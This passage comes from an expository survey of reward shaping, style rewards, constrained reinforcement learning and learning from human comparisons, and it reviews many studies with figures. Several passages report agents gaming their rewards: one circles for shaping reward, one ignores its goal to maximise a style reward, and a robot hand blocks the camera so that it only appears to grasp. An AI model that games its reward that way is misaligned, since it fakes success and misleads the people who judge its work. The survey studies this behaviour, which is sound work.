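Forbes and colleagues propose changing the bonus only when it would mislead the agent. Their method, ADOPS, separately estimates how much task reward and how much bonus the agent can expect. If an action is worse than the agent's usual behaviour according to the task estimate, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS reduces the bonus just enough to prevent this. If an action is at least as good according to the task estimate, but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. Otherwise, the agent receives the original bonus.

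The total bonus can then depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping rules out. This is consistent with the proof by Ng and colleagues, which covers added rewards that must work in any environment, whereas ADOPS uses estimates learned in the agent's own environment. The new guarantee depends on those estimates becoming accurate and on the learning algorithm settling on a policy that no small change would improve.

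Forbes and colleagues ran three versions of ADOPS 20 times each. All three versions scored higher on average than the ordinary novelty bonus and the earlier methods that preserve optimal policies. The best version phased in its corrections as the estimates improved, and its advantage over the ordinary bonus was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

### Shaping rewards written by language models

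Language models can now write shaping rewards as program code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 write them for a range of tasks, including nine in small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers compared a single attempt by the model with a version in which it could revise its code up to three times after seeing the results of short training runs. For four of the tasks, the average success rates over ten runs were as follows:

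| Task | No shaping | Single attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped greatly in tasks where the agent had to complete several steps in order and could earn reward for each one. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent only had to navigate to a goal, every kind of shaping lowered the average success rate.

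These rewards were not potential-based, and one of them had the same fault as the reward in the bicycle example. It gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward in DoorKey, so 50 steps earned as much as the task's maximum reward. The agent walked in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. In other cases the language model made errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

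The benefit of revision is less certain than the table suggests. The revision prompts included a list of common mistakes that the single-attempt prompt lacked. When the language model received only the numerical results and a request for something better, success on KeyCorridor was 11.5%. With the list but without the automatic diagnosis of what had gone wrong, it was 70.7%. The researchers then gave the same complete instructions for both single attempts and revisions. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

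The diagnosis could also mislead, because it flagged a reward as suspicious if the agent earned a lot of it but seldom succeeded, which can happen while an agent is making real progress. In a test with only three runs, removing this check raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

### Potentials learned from images

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision language model, which can process images and text, to supply the potential instead of the reward. The model receives a short description of the goal and two images of a simulated robot arm at work, and judges which image is closer to the goal. A separate network learns from many such judgements to give each image a score between 0 and 0.9, which serves as the potential. The maximum is below the task reward of 1 so that reaching the goal always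 remains attractive.

The vision language model's judgements were often poor when the researchers checked them against the true positions of the robot and objects on seven tasks. Accuracy ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, even though the researchers showed it every pair in both orders.

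Agents with the potential-based reward still learned faster on all seven tasks than agents with the task reward alone, though only slightly faster where the judgements were no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the learned score directly to the task reward, as an earlier method does. This worked about as well as the potential-based reward for opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and operate a light switch.

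To isolate the effect of accuracy, the researchers replaced the vision language model with a program that gave correct judgements at a fixed rate. They ran each setting 20 times on a task where the robot had to open a door. Agents learned more efficiently when at least 60% of the judgements were correct. When most were wrong, agents tended to start out worse than with the task reward alone, but they learned to open the door even when every judgement was wrong.

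The potential in this method changes during training as new judgements come in. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof that a changing potential still leaves the optimal policies unchanged, although shaping no longer amounts to a one-time change in the initial estimates. Many algorithms store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly, so the researchers recalculate the stored shaping rewards whenever the potential changes.

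*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the reward can change during training. The survey describes the link between the speed of these changes and the stability of learning as an unresolved problem.

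## Adding a reward for style: weights, thresholds and constraints

Potential-based shaping is safe to use because it preserves the order of all policies, but for the same reason it cannot set a style. An agent trained to the optimum will perform as well on the task as it would have without shaping, and will show no more of the desired style. To reliably produce a new style, a reward has to change which policy is best or choose among policies that were tied.

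### Three ways past a wall

Suppose a game character has to get round a wall to reach a goal, and the designer wants it to keep its distance from the wall. Each second, the character receives a task reward of -1 and a style reward equal to its distance from the wall in metres multiplied by a weight w. It can scrape along the wall, take a more central route, or stand in the open until the episode times out after 60 seconds.

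| Behaviour | Time | Distance | Total return | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall route | 10 s | 0.5 m | -10 + 5w | -9.5 | -9.0 | -8.5 |
| Central route | 12 s | 1.5 m | -12 + 18w | -10.2 | -8.4 | -6.6 |
| Standing in the open | 60 s | 3 m | -60 + 180w | -42 | -24 | -6 |

The central route beats the wall route if 13w is more than 2, which means w must be above about 0.154. It beats standing in the open if 162w is less than 48, which means w must be below about 0.296. If w is below this range, the character still scrapes along the wall, and if w is above it, the character never goes to the goal.

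This range also depends on things unrelated to style. If the time limit were 30 seconds, the upper end would drop to 0.25. If someone redesigned the level so that the central route took 13 seconds, the lower end would rise to about 0.207, and a weight of 0.2 would no longer work.

Suppose the designer uses the same style reward in potential-based form, where the potential is w times the distance from the wall and becomes 0 when the episode ends. If the character starts 0.5 metres from the wall and there is no discounting, the shaping rewards add up to -0.5w for all three behaviours. The character gains reward when it steps away from the wall but loses it again by the end, so the wall route earns the highest total reward at every w.

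### Three fighters with different weights

Weights chosen by hand can produce clearly different styles. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) at the South Korean game company NCSOFT trained three agents to duel in the online game *Blade & Soul*. Each player tries to reduce the other's health to zero within three minutes. Ten times a second, the agent chooses a skill, a direction to move in and whether to face the opponent.

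All three agents received 10 for a win and -10 for a loss. They also received the change in their lead in health, where full health counts as 10. The researchers then varied three settings to make one agent aggressive, one balanced and one defensive:

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per time step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of own health to opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
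| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a match | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins against an agent without style rewards | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The defensive agent's matches lasted almost the full three minutes, nearly three times as long as the aggressive agent's. Match length is only a proxy for aggression, and the time penalty directly targets match length, but the difference is large for such small penalties. The agents discounted rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, so the discounted total of the aggressive agent's future time penalties was at most 0.008 / (1 − 0.995) = 1.6, compared with a reward of 10 for an immediate win.

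Oh and colleagues call their method reward shaping and cite the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, but these rewards are not potential-based in that paper's sense, so they can change how the agents fight. The penalties for time and distance accumulate. The health reward is the change in a score, but nothing cancels that score at the end of the match, so the final lead in health still counts towards the return.

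Each of the three agents won about 60% of its 1,000 matches against the agent without style rewards, so their styles did not make them weak. But they had also trained against one another, whereas the other agent had trained only against earlier versions of itself. A separate comparison suggests that the variety of opponents mattered, at least for some styles. The defensive agent won 75.3% of its matches against unfamiliar opponents after training against all three styles, and 56.5% after training only against its own style. The aggressive agent won about 65% either way.

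The researchers then tested the agents against five professional players. To make the matches fairer, they delayed the agents' decisions by 230 milliseconds, about a professional's reaction time, and gave both sides the same type of character and the same skills. The agents won 21 of 34 matches, including three of the seven played at an event during the game's 2018 world championship.

The aggressive agent had the lowest win rate against the agent without style rewards but by far the best record against people. Interviews after the first matches suggested that it did well against people partly because they often need a short break between exchanges, which it never gave them. The exact win rates mean little, because each style played only 10 to 12 matches and two of the professionals chose how many matches to play. Still, the same style can help against one kind of opponent and not against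 another.

Milani and colleagues also set their penalties by hand for the navigation agent that passed their test with human judges. They looked at clips of earlier agents, listed what seemed wrong and wrote penalties to match. The camera penalty applied only when the change in angle exceeded 0.15, so the agent could make small corrections without being penalised.

### Microsoft's navigation study

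The Microsoft Research team whose agent scraped along two walls also reports trouble with weights. A heavily weighted penalty for being near the walls made the agent take a path too far from them. With a worse combination of rewards, the agent hacked the style reward by ignoring the goal and moving to the point farthest from the walls, like the character that stands in the open.

The team wanted to spare designers from writing a style reward. They started with an agent that could already reach the goal and showed a designer pairs of short clips of its movement. The researchers played the designer's role themselves. The designer picked the clip closer to the desired style, and a network learned a style reward from these choices. The agent then trained further on the sum of the task and style rewards and produced new clips for the designer to compare.

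Starting from a competent agent takes much less computation than training a new one for every style. It also lets engineers train one agent on the task and leave the styles to designers.

Fifty comparisons were enough to get the desired behaviour. The researchers counted a training run as successful if the agent's average distance from the nearest wall was large enough and it still reached the goal in an acceptable time. The task was simple and the style easy to measure, and they expected more complex styles to need more comparisons. They had not yet tested the method with real designers.

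The agent's first attempts at the new style failed because it gave the style too much weight and no longer did the task properly. The researchers then used potential-based shaping, subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current total at each step. They reported that training became better at both keeping the task reward high and producing the style.

Aytemiz and colleagues also wanted to spare designers from choosing a weight, because a weight has no obvious meaning. They ask what it would mean for the style reward to be twice the task reward. A task reward can be easier to interpret. For example, if the agent loses 1 point per second, a return of -15 means it took 15 seconds.

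The designer sets a threshold, the lowest acceptable task return, and an automatic scheduler adjusts the weight of the style reward. The weight is at its maximum when the agent does the task as well as it did before the style reward was added, and it falls linearly to 0 as the task return drops to the threshold. For example, if the task return was originally 150 and the threshold is 110, a return of 130 gives the style reward half its maximum weight.

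The researchers tried five thresholds from 150 to 110. In each experiment, the task return started at 150 and fell to about the threshold. The lower the threshold, the farther the agent kept from the walls. With a threshold of 150, the agent could not give up any task reward, so it stayed close to the walls.

For the three behaviours in the table, a designer could set a limit of 15 seconds, which rules out standing in the open but permits the central route. The designer doesn't need to know that w has to be between 0.154 and 0.296.

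### Why the agent left the walls

Potential-based shaping preserves the order of policies, so it is puzzling that Microsoft's agent showed more style with it. Aytemiz and colleagues write that the technique "doesn't change resulting agent behavior" and only makes that behaviour easier to reach. But by the theorem, a fully trained agent behaves in the way that is best for the task reward alone, which in this task meant scraping along the walls. The team does not explain the discrepancy, so the explanations below are inferences.

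Training may have stopped before the agent reached the optimum. Many algorithms rely on a network that estimates values, and the estimates of an agent trained only on the task would not yet include the style reward. Until they did, each step away from a wall would look like a gain. This is consistent with Wiewiora's result, in which shaping is equivalent to a change in the initial estimates, which can affect behaviour until training corrects them. If this is what happened, the style would have faded with more training.

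Neural networks also do not always find the best policy, and shaping can lead them to a different one. For example, the simulated humanoid no longer ran with its legs turned inwards after shaping, and it became slightly better at its task. Microsoft's agent, however, got worse at its task whenever the threshold allowed it to, so it was not just escaping from a poor policy.

Another possibility is that the shaping was not exact. The blog post describes subtracting the previous style reward without a discount. As with the humanoid, this would leave a small part of the style reward as an ordinary reward at every step (1% if the discount factor was 0.99). In the three-way example, with one step per second, weights from roughly 15 to 30 would then make the central route the best. Those are about 100 times the weights that work for the direct style reward, but an automatic scheduler might well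 reach them. This is a guess, because Microsoft's accounts do not give the agent's discount factor.

The way episodes ended is a less likely cause, although researchers very often cut episodes off in states with a nonzero potential, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. The wall route and the central route both end at the goal, so they would receive the same final potential, and discounting it would favour the quicker route. Ending episodes with a nonzero potential could encourage the agent to run out of time far from the walls, but not to take a central path to the goal.

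The simplest explanation for the threshold results would be that the experiments used an ordinary style reward. The workshop paper presents potential-based shaping and the scheduler as separate improvements and does not make clear whether these runs used both. An ordinary style reward, or one left over from inexact shaping, would explain the steady increase in distance as the threshold fell better than early stopping does. One way to test this would be to train for much longer with the exact formula and see whether the agent goes back to the walls.

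### Constraints and their multipliers

The scheduler's threshold is a form of constraint. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected return subject to limits on other quantities. With a single limit, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_R its expected return, J_C the expected total of some cost, and d the limit on that cost. A common approach combines the two in an expression called the Lagrangian:

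L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

The multiplier λ is a weight that is never negative. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy on the reward R − λC, as it would on any other reward, and the algorithm then corrects the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_C(π) − d])

where η sets the size of the correction. If the cost is above the limit, λ rises and the cost matters more to the agent. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the agent can concentrate on the task.

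Suppose the character at the wall must keep an average distance of at least 1.5 metres. The cost per second is 1.5 minus its distance, and the limit is 0. The total cost is then 10 for the wall route, 0 for the central route and -90 for standing in the open. With λ at 0, the character takes the wall route. If η is 0.015, λ rises to 0.15, and the character still takes the wall route. λ then rises to 0.3, and the character switches to the central route. The total cost now equals the limit, so λ stays at 0.3.

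The size of the correction still matters. If η is 0.06, λ jumps straight to 0.6 and the character stands in the open. The cost of -90 then sends λ back to 0, the character returns to the wall, and the cycle repeats. This is an extreme case with only three behaviours, but real training can oscillate too.

### Five requirements at once

Roy and colleagues at Ubisoft and the research institute Mila first measured how hard it is to find weights by trial and error. A simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. The researchers trained an agent for every combination of seven penalty weights per requirement, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

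With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also did the task well. With the marker and lava requirements, only two of 49 agents met both and managed the task. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. A finer grid might have included weights that work, since the right range can be narrow, but each attempt requires a complete training run.

They then turned the requirements into constraints. Each cost is 1 at each step where the character does something unwanted, such as standing in lava, and 0 otherwise. The average cost is therefore the share of steps on which this happens, so the designer can set the limit as a percentage. With costs in other units, researchers sometimes have to train an agent without constraints first to find out what limit is reasonable.

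The designer can also make a cost of this kind require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, just by swapping the 0s and 1s. In an ordinary reward, changing a penalty into a bonus can have a side effect, because a bonus at every step encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while a penalty encourages it to end the episode early.

The full set had five requirements, each with its own limit:

| Behaviour | Largest share of time allowed |
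|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy | 1% |

The agents learned the task with any one of these constraints. With all five together, they learned to satisfy the constraints but failed at the task entirely. They had settled into a trivial behaviour that violated no constraints, and most ways of improving on it would have violated one along the way.

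Part of the difficulty came from a safeguard that rescales the weights of the task and the constraints so that they always add up to 1. Without it, if the agent cannot satisfy a constraint for a long time, the constraint's multiplier keeps growing and can disrupt all learning. The researchers demonstrated this by forbidding an agent to touch the ground at all, which was impossible. Learning had broken down by the time they replaced this rule with a reasonable one, after 7.5 million steps.

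The agent then learned stably, but the task could end up with almost no weight. Each rescaled weight is proportional to e^z, where z is adjustable for each constraint and fixed for the task. If z is 3 higher for all five constraints than for the task, the task receives only about 1% of the total weight.

The researchers solved this by making success a constraint as well. The agent had to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes, so repeated failure increased the weight on success. With this constraint, the agents satisfied all five requirements and completed the task. They learned much faster when the weight on success was also applied to the ordinary task reward, which includes small rewards for progress towards the goal. Roy and colleagues call this a bootstrap constraint. Once the agent succeeds often enough, the extra weight shrinks and the other requirements have more influence on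 what it learns.

The method also worked on a much larger map with buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. The agent had four constraints, including spending at most 0.1% of its time in lava, and needed up to 50 million training steps.

The comparison with fixed weights is not quite even, because the agents in the grid search trained for three million steps and those with five constraints trained for ten million. But one constrained run replaced a search over hundreds of combinations, and the limits were in units a designer can understand. The approach does require a program that can recognise each behaviour, which is easy for lava but much harder for stealth.

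### Less shaking and spinning

A limit on unwanted behaviour assumes the designer knows how much of it the agent needs. Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Towards Human-Like RL*, with agents that shook from side to side and spun far more than people do. In a banana-collecting game, an agent has to turn back and forth a little to do well, but nobody knows in advance how much.

Their method, Adaptive Behavioral Costs, therefore constrains the task return, as Microsoft's scheduler does. It minimises shaking and spinning while keeping the return above a threshold. They suggest a threshold of 80% of the return an agent achieves without any concern for style.

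The shaking cost is the number of changes from left to right or right to left in the agent's last eight left, right or neutral actions, divided by 7, the largest number possible. The spinning cost is 1 whenever the agent has turned a full circle.

At each step, the agent receives r − ΛC, where r is the task reward, C is the sum of the two costs and Λ is a weight that depends on recent performance:

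Λ = W / (1 + e^(−(V − T)/h))

Here V is the average return over the last ten episodes, T is the threshold, W is the maximum weight and h determines how gradually the weight Λ changes. When V is far below T, Λ is close to 0, so the style reward barely affects how the agent learns the task. Λ is half of W when V equals T, and approaches W as V rises further.

In the banana game, this agent earned nearly as much reward as one trained on the task alone, with much less shaking and almost no spinning. An agent with a fixed weight of 1 did clearly worse at the task. It hardly shook, but by the end of training it spun about as much as the agent trained on the task alone, because the shaking penalty had dominated its reward. Each result is an average over only three runs.

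Ho and colleagues also recorded 80 games by eight people. All the agents collected more than the people did, and agents trained with a version of the method that used a more conventional multiplier shook about as much as the people did. But nobody judged whether the agents looked human, and an agent that avoids these two habits can still move strangely in other ways.

In three other games, the method almost eliminated both habits with little loss of performance, though a fixed weight also worked in one of them, a game of laser tag. The method did less well in a game where the agent has to search for a hidden platform. Once the agent was finding the platform often, the penalty grew and discouraged the turning that the search required. The agent's return then dropped, and its performance kept fluctuating. The method assumes that an agent can do the task without much of the unwanted behaviour,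 which wasn't possible in this game.

### Trade-offs that no fixed weight can reach

Adjusting a weight automatically saves effort, but some trade-offs can't be reached with any fixed weight. Suppose the character can also take a fourth route, which lasts 11 seconds at a distance of 0.8 metres from the wall. A designer who can allow at most 11 seconds would choose it, because the only quicker route passes closer to the wall. Its total return is -11 + 8.8w. No weight makes it the best route, because it beats the wall route only if w is above about 0.263, and the central route beats it whenever w is above about 0.109.

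On a graph of task return against style return, this route lies in a dent between the wall route and the central route. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line towards the options from outside until it touches one, so no choice of weights will select a route in the dent. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is where sin x equals the limit. But minimising cos x + c sin x always gives one end of the range. If c is below 1, the result is π/2, which breaks the limit, and if c is above 1, it is 0, which is needlessly strict.

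The dents disappear if an agent can mix its policies and only averages matter. A character that takes the wall route in half its episodes and the central route in the other half averages 11 seconds and a style return of 11.5w, which is better than the fourth route's 8.8w. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general result that if the achievable combinations of returns form a convex set (one without dents), every efficient trade-off is optimal for some set of weights.

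Even if a policy is optimal for some weight, training may not find it. The half-and-half mixture is optimal only when w is exactly 2/13, and at that weight the wall route, the central route and every mixture of the two earn the same reward.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows how this affects an agent patrolling a central room and two side rooms. From the centre, the agent must go to one of the side rooms, and from a side room it can return or stay. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Flipping a fair coin at every choice is an optimal solution, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each room.

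Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in the centre and a fixed weight per step in each side room. No choice of weights makes the policies that meet the requirement the only optimal ones. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the centre at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the side rooms. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent goes to that room and stays. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same.

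Training with an adjustable multiplier does not converge to such a policy either. The multiplier rises while the agent neglects a room, and when it passes 1, the agent goes to that room and stays until the multiplier has fallen again. The agent divides its time correctly over the whole of training, but not under the policy it has at any one moment. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy could end up with a guard that never leaves one room.

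Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train the agent to respond to any values of the multipliers, and keep updating the values while the agent is in use. The multipliers then record which rooms the agent has neglected. In a larger test with four regions, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. It met all four requirements in each of 100 long runs.

Limits on averages also allow style to vary from one episode to the next. The half-and-half character satisfies an average limit of 11 seconds, but players will see it scrape along the wall every other time. Similarly, an agent allowed to be off the ground 40% of the time on average could walk normally in some episodes and hop through others. If the style has to be right in every episode, the designer needs to limit what happens in each one.

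### Preferences and requirements

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong choice for non-negotiable requirements, partly for reasons of accountability. If a rule states that a language model must give no unsafe answers, anyone can check whether the model complies. But when unsafe answers only incur a penalty, someone can relax the rule by slightly lowering the penalty's weight, and the change will look like routine tuning.

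They also show that adjustable multipliers can be easier to tune. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average to within a percentage point of 70%. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of 20 correction sizes on the same scale did. The classifier was then 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight. Their experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, where an agent's changing behaviour makes the costs harder to estimate.

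Their argument does not always favour constraints for style, because they recommend penalties for soft preferences, and many styles are soft preferences. A designer who would like a guard to be somewhat sneakier has no natural limit to set. If the firm requirement is that the guard still does its job, it makes sense to put the constraint on the task, as Microsoft's team and Ho and colleagues did.

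Some recent work still uses a fixed weight. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a small simulated cleaning task in which the agent can earn reward without doing what the designer intended. It keeps the multiplier constant, so in practice the constraint is a penalty. An equation specific to this environment guarantees a minimum level of real performance if the cost stays under a strict cap. A designer of a commercial game is unlikely to have such an equation.

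An adjustable multiplier also gives the agent no reason to stay well within a limit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports experiments with simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents and whose speed is limited. In two of the three tasks, the robots had no constraint cost after 100,000 steps. The cost then grew as they learned to use the remaining allowance to earn more reward. One robot exceeded its limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps before returning below it. A designer who limits time off the ground to 40% should expect an agent to use all of it if jumping earns more reward, and perhaps to exceed it if training stops while the agent is over the limit.

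*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) drops the task reward. The designer describes everything a robot should do as constraints, and the multipliers determine how much each one counts, so the designer doesn't have to balance weights by hand. But the formulation doesn't favour one way of satisfying all the constraints over another, so it leaves the rest of the robot's style unspecified.

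## Learning a style from human comparisons and demonstrations

A designer who has no program to measure stealth may still be able to say which of two clips looks stealthier, or to record a few minutes of stealthy play. Several methods turn these comparisons or recordings into a reward, or into a policy that the agent must stay close to.

### Recognising a style and describing it

These methods assume that people recognise a style more easily than they can write it as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an informal test in which researchers spent two hours writing a reward to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on the robot's height, among other things. The robot flipped, but much less gracefully than one trained on about 900 human choices between pairs of clips,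 which took less than an hour to collect. The test covered only one behaviour, and the people who compared the two flips had also developed the method.

If a style is easy to recognise, different people should recognise it in the same clips. In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had three people compare 100 pairs of clips of a simulated two-legged robot. The judges agreed 84% of the time on which robot was faster, but only 72% of the time on which moved more like a human. Most of the disagreement was about whether two clips were equal. Without those cases, agreement rose to 99% for speed and 86% for human-likeness, and the remaining disagreements were opposite answers.

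Vaguer styles also take more comparisons to learn. A network trained on 800 of the comparisons correctly predicted 92% of people's answers about speed, and training on four times as many barely improved its accuracy. For human-likeness, the same increase raised accuracy from 79% to 88%. If the judges disagree, the network may learn an average that matches nobody's taste. A studio can avoid this by having one consistent designer do all the judging.

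Judges can also reward behaviour that only looks right. OpenAI trained a robot to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges see depth. A short clip can also hide a problem, such as a guard that creeps convincingly for two seconds but is going in circles.

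### From pairs of clips to a reward

Earlier researchers had trained agents on human comparisons, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach practical for agents with large neural networks. The agent first acts more or less at random. A program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.

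A second network, the reward network, gives a reward to every step of a clip. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

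Suppose a designer wants a stealthy guard, and the reward network currently gives clip A a total reward of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The predicted probability that the designer will choose A is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. If the designer chooses B, training raises the rewards for the steps in B and lowers those for the steps in A. The gradient on each total is proportional to 0.73, the predicted probability of the clip the designer rejected. If the designer chooses A, training raises the rewards in A and lowers those in B, with a gradient proportional to only 0.27.

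People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The prediction then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The correction matters more when the totals are far apart, such as 10 and 0. Without it, the predicted probability of someone choosing the worse clip would be almost zero, and one mistaken answer could distort the reward.

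The agent then trains on the learned reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. As its behaviour changes, it produces new clips, and the person compares some of these too. To choose which pairs to show, the researchers trained three reward networks and picked the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

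The new clips are essential. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, the reward network was never trained on the behaviour of a more skilful agent. In the table tennis game *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

### What an hour of comparisons can teach

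Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons to train the backflip, 800 to train another simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train an agent to drive level with other cars in the racing game *Enduro*, where the usual aim is to overtake them. The driving agent stayed almost exactly level much of the time but had trouble when the background changed.

The researchers judged these three behaviours themselves. They also tested the method on eight standard robot tasks, where most of the comparisons came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds on each. After 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' real rewards. On one task they did better than agents trained on simulated comparisons that perfectly matched the real reward, apparently because the contractors had been asked to prefer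 robots that stood upright. The real reward also included a hand-written bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful.

In all these experiments, the learned reward replaced the task reward. The agent that ran on one leg had no separate reward for moving forward, so it had to learn both what to do and how to do it from the comparisons. In Microsoft's navigation study, the agent kept its task reward and needed only 50 comparisons. Keeping the task reward is closer to what a game designer would want.

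Pretrained AI models can replace the human judges, which makes comparisons much cheaper. *MAPL* (2026) applies this to walking robots and has the model make a separate comparison for each of several objectives, because a good gait has to satisfy all of them. But the model's judgements may be poor, as Müller and Kudenko found with their vision language model. Even a more accurate model would help with style only if its judgements matched the designer's taste.

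### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Someone who can perform a style can demonstrate it instead of comparing clips. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of the demonstrations to search for a reward under which that behaviour would be a good choice.

Inferring a reward from a demonstration is difficult because many rewards are consistent with it. Suppose a designer steers the character from the three-way example along the central route, which happens to be carpeted. The designer may have wanted to stay away from the wall, to walk on carpet, or to pass through the middle of the room. A reward that is always 0 is also consistent with the demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal, including the designer's. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so each candidate reward also has countless equivalent variants.

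More demonstrations in the same room cannot separate these explanations. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which differences between rewards cannot be detected even with unlimited data. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates lead to the same policy. Whether the agent likes carpet or dislikes walls doesn't matter if it will only ever walk through this room, but the two preferences would lead to different behaviour in a level where the carpet runs along the wall. Demonstrations from several levels can therefore help to tell them apart.

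Comparisons also leave some ambiguity about the reward. If the reward network added 5 to the reward for every step, the totals of two equally long clips would rise equally, so its predictions of which clip people prefer would not change. But an agent that could prolong its episodes would have a strong incentive to do so. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average 0 and used episodes that did not end early when the agent failed.

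### Fusing a task policy with a style policy

Electronic Arts avoided inverse reinforcement learning for its shooting game partly because of this ambiguity. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2021) did use the method in *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents* to train small policies that each add one habit to an existing agent.

They trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the agent's. It estimates the probability that action a in state s came from the demonstrator as

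D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s))

where f is a learned score and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy would choose this action. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The agent therefore earns a positive reward for actions that it chooses less often than their score warrants. As it chooses them more often, the reward falls towards 0. The score f is the sum of a reward and a potential-based shaping term, both of which the method learns from the demonstrations.

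The researchers used *DeepCrawl*, a game they had built for such studies, in which a character fights an opponent on a map of 10 by 10 tiles. The game creates a new map for every match, so a discriminator might learn to recognise the demonstrator's maps instead of the demonstrator's style. To avoid this, the researchers learned the reward on a small fixed set of maps, with one demonstration for each, and then used it to train the style policy on all maps.

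The resulting agent has a task policy and a style policy, and needs a rule for combining them. Sestini and colleagues compared four rules:

- Mixture: average the two policies' probabilities for each action.
- Product: multiply the probabilities, then rescale them to add up to 1.
- Entropy threshold: follow the style policy if its entropy, a measure of how undecided it is, is lower than the task policy's entropy plus a fixed margin. Otherwise follow the task policy.
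- Entropy-weighted mixture: give the task policy a weight of H and the style policy a weight of 1 − H, where H is the style policy's entropy on a scale from 0 to 1.

An example with two actions shows how they differ. Suppose the task policy attacks at close range with probability 30% and from a distance otherwise, and the margin in the threshold rule is 0. The combined probability of a close attack then depends on how strongly the style policy favours one:

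| Rule | Style policy undecided (50%) | Style policy almost certain (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 40% | 64.5% |
| Product | 30% | 98% |
| Entropy threshold | 30% | 99% |
| Entropy-weighted mixture | 30% | 93% |

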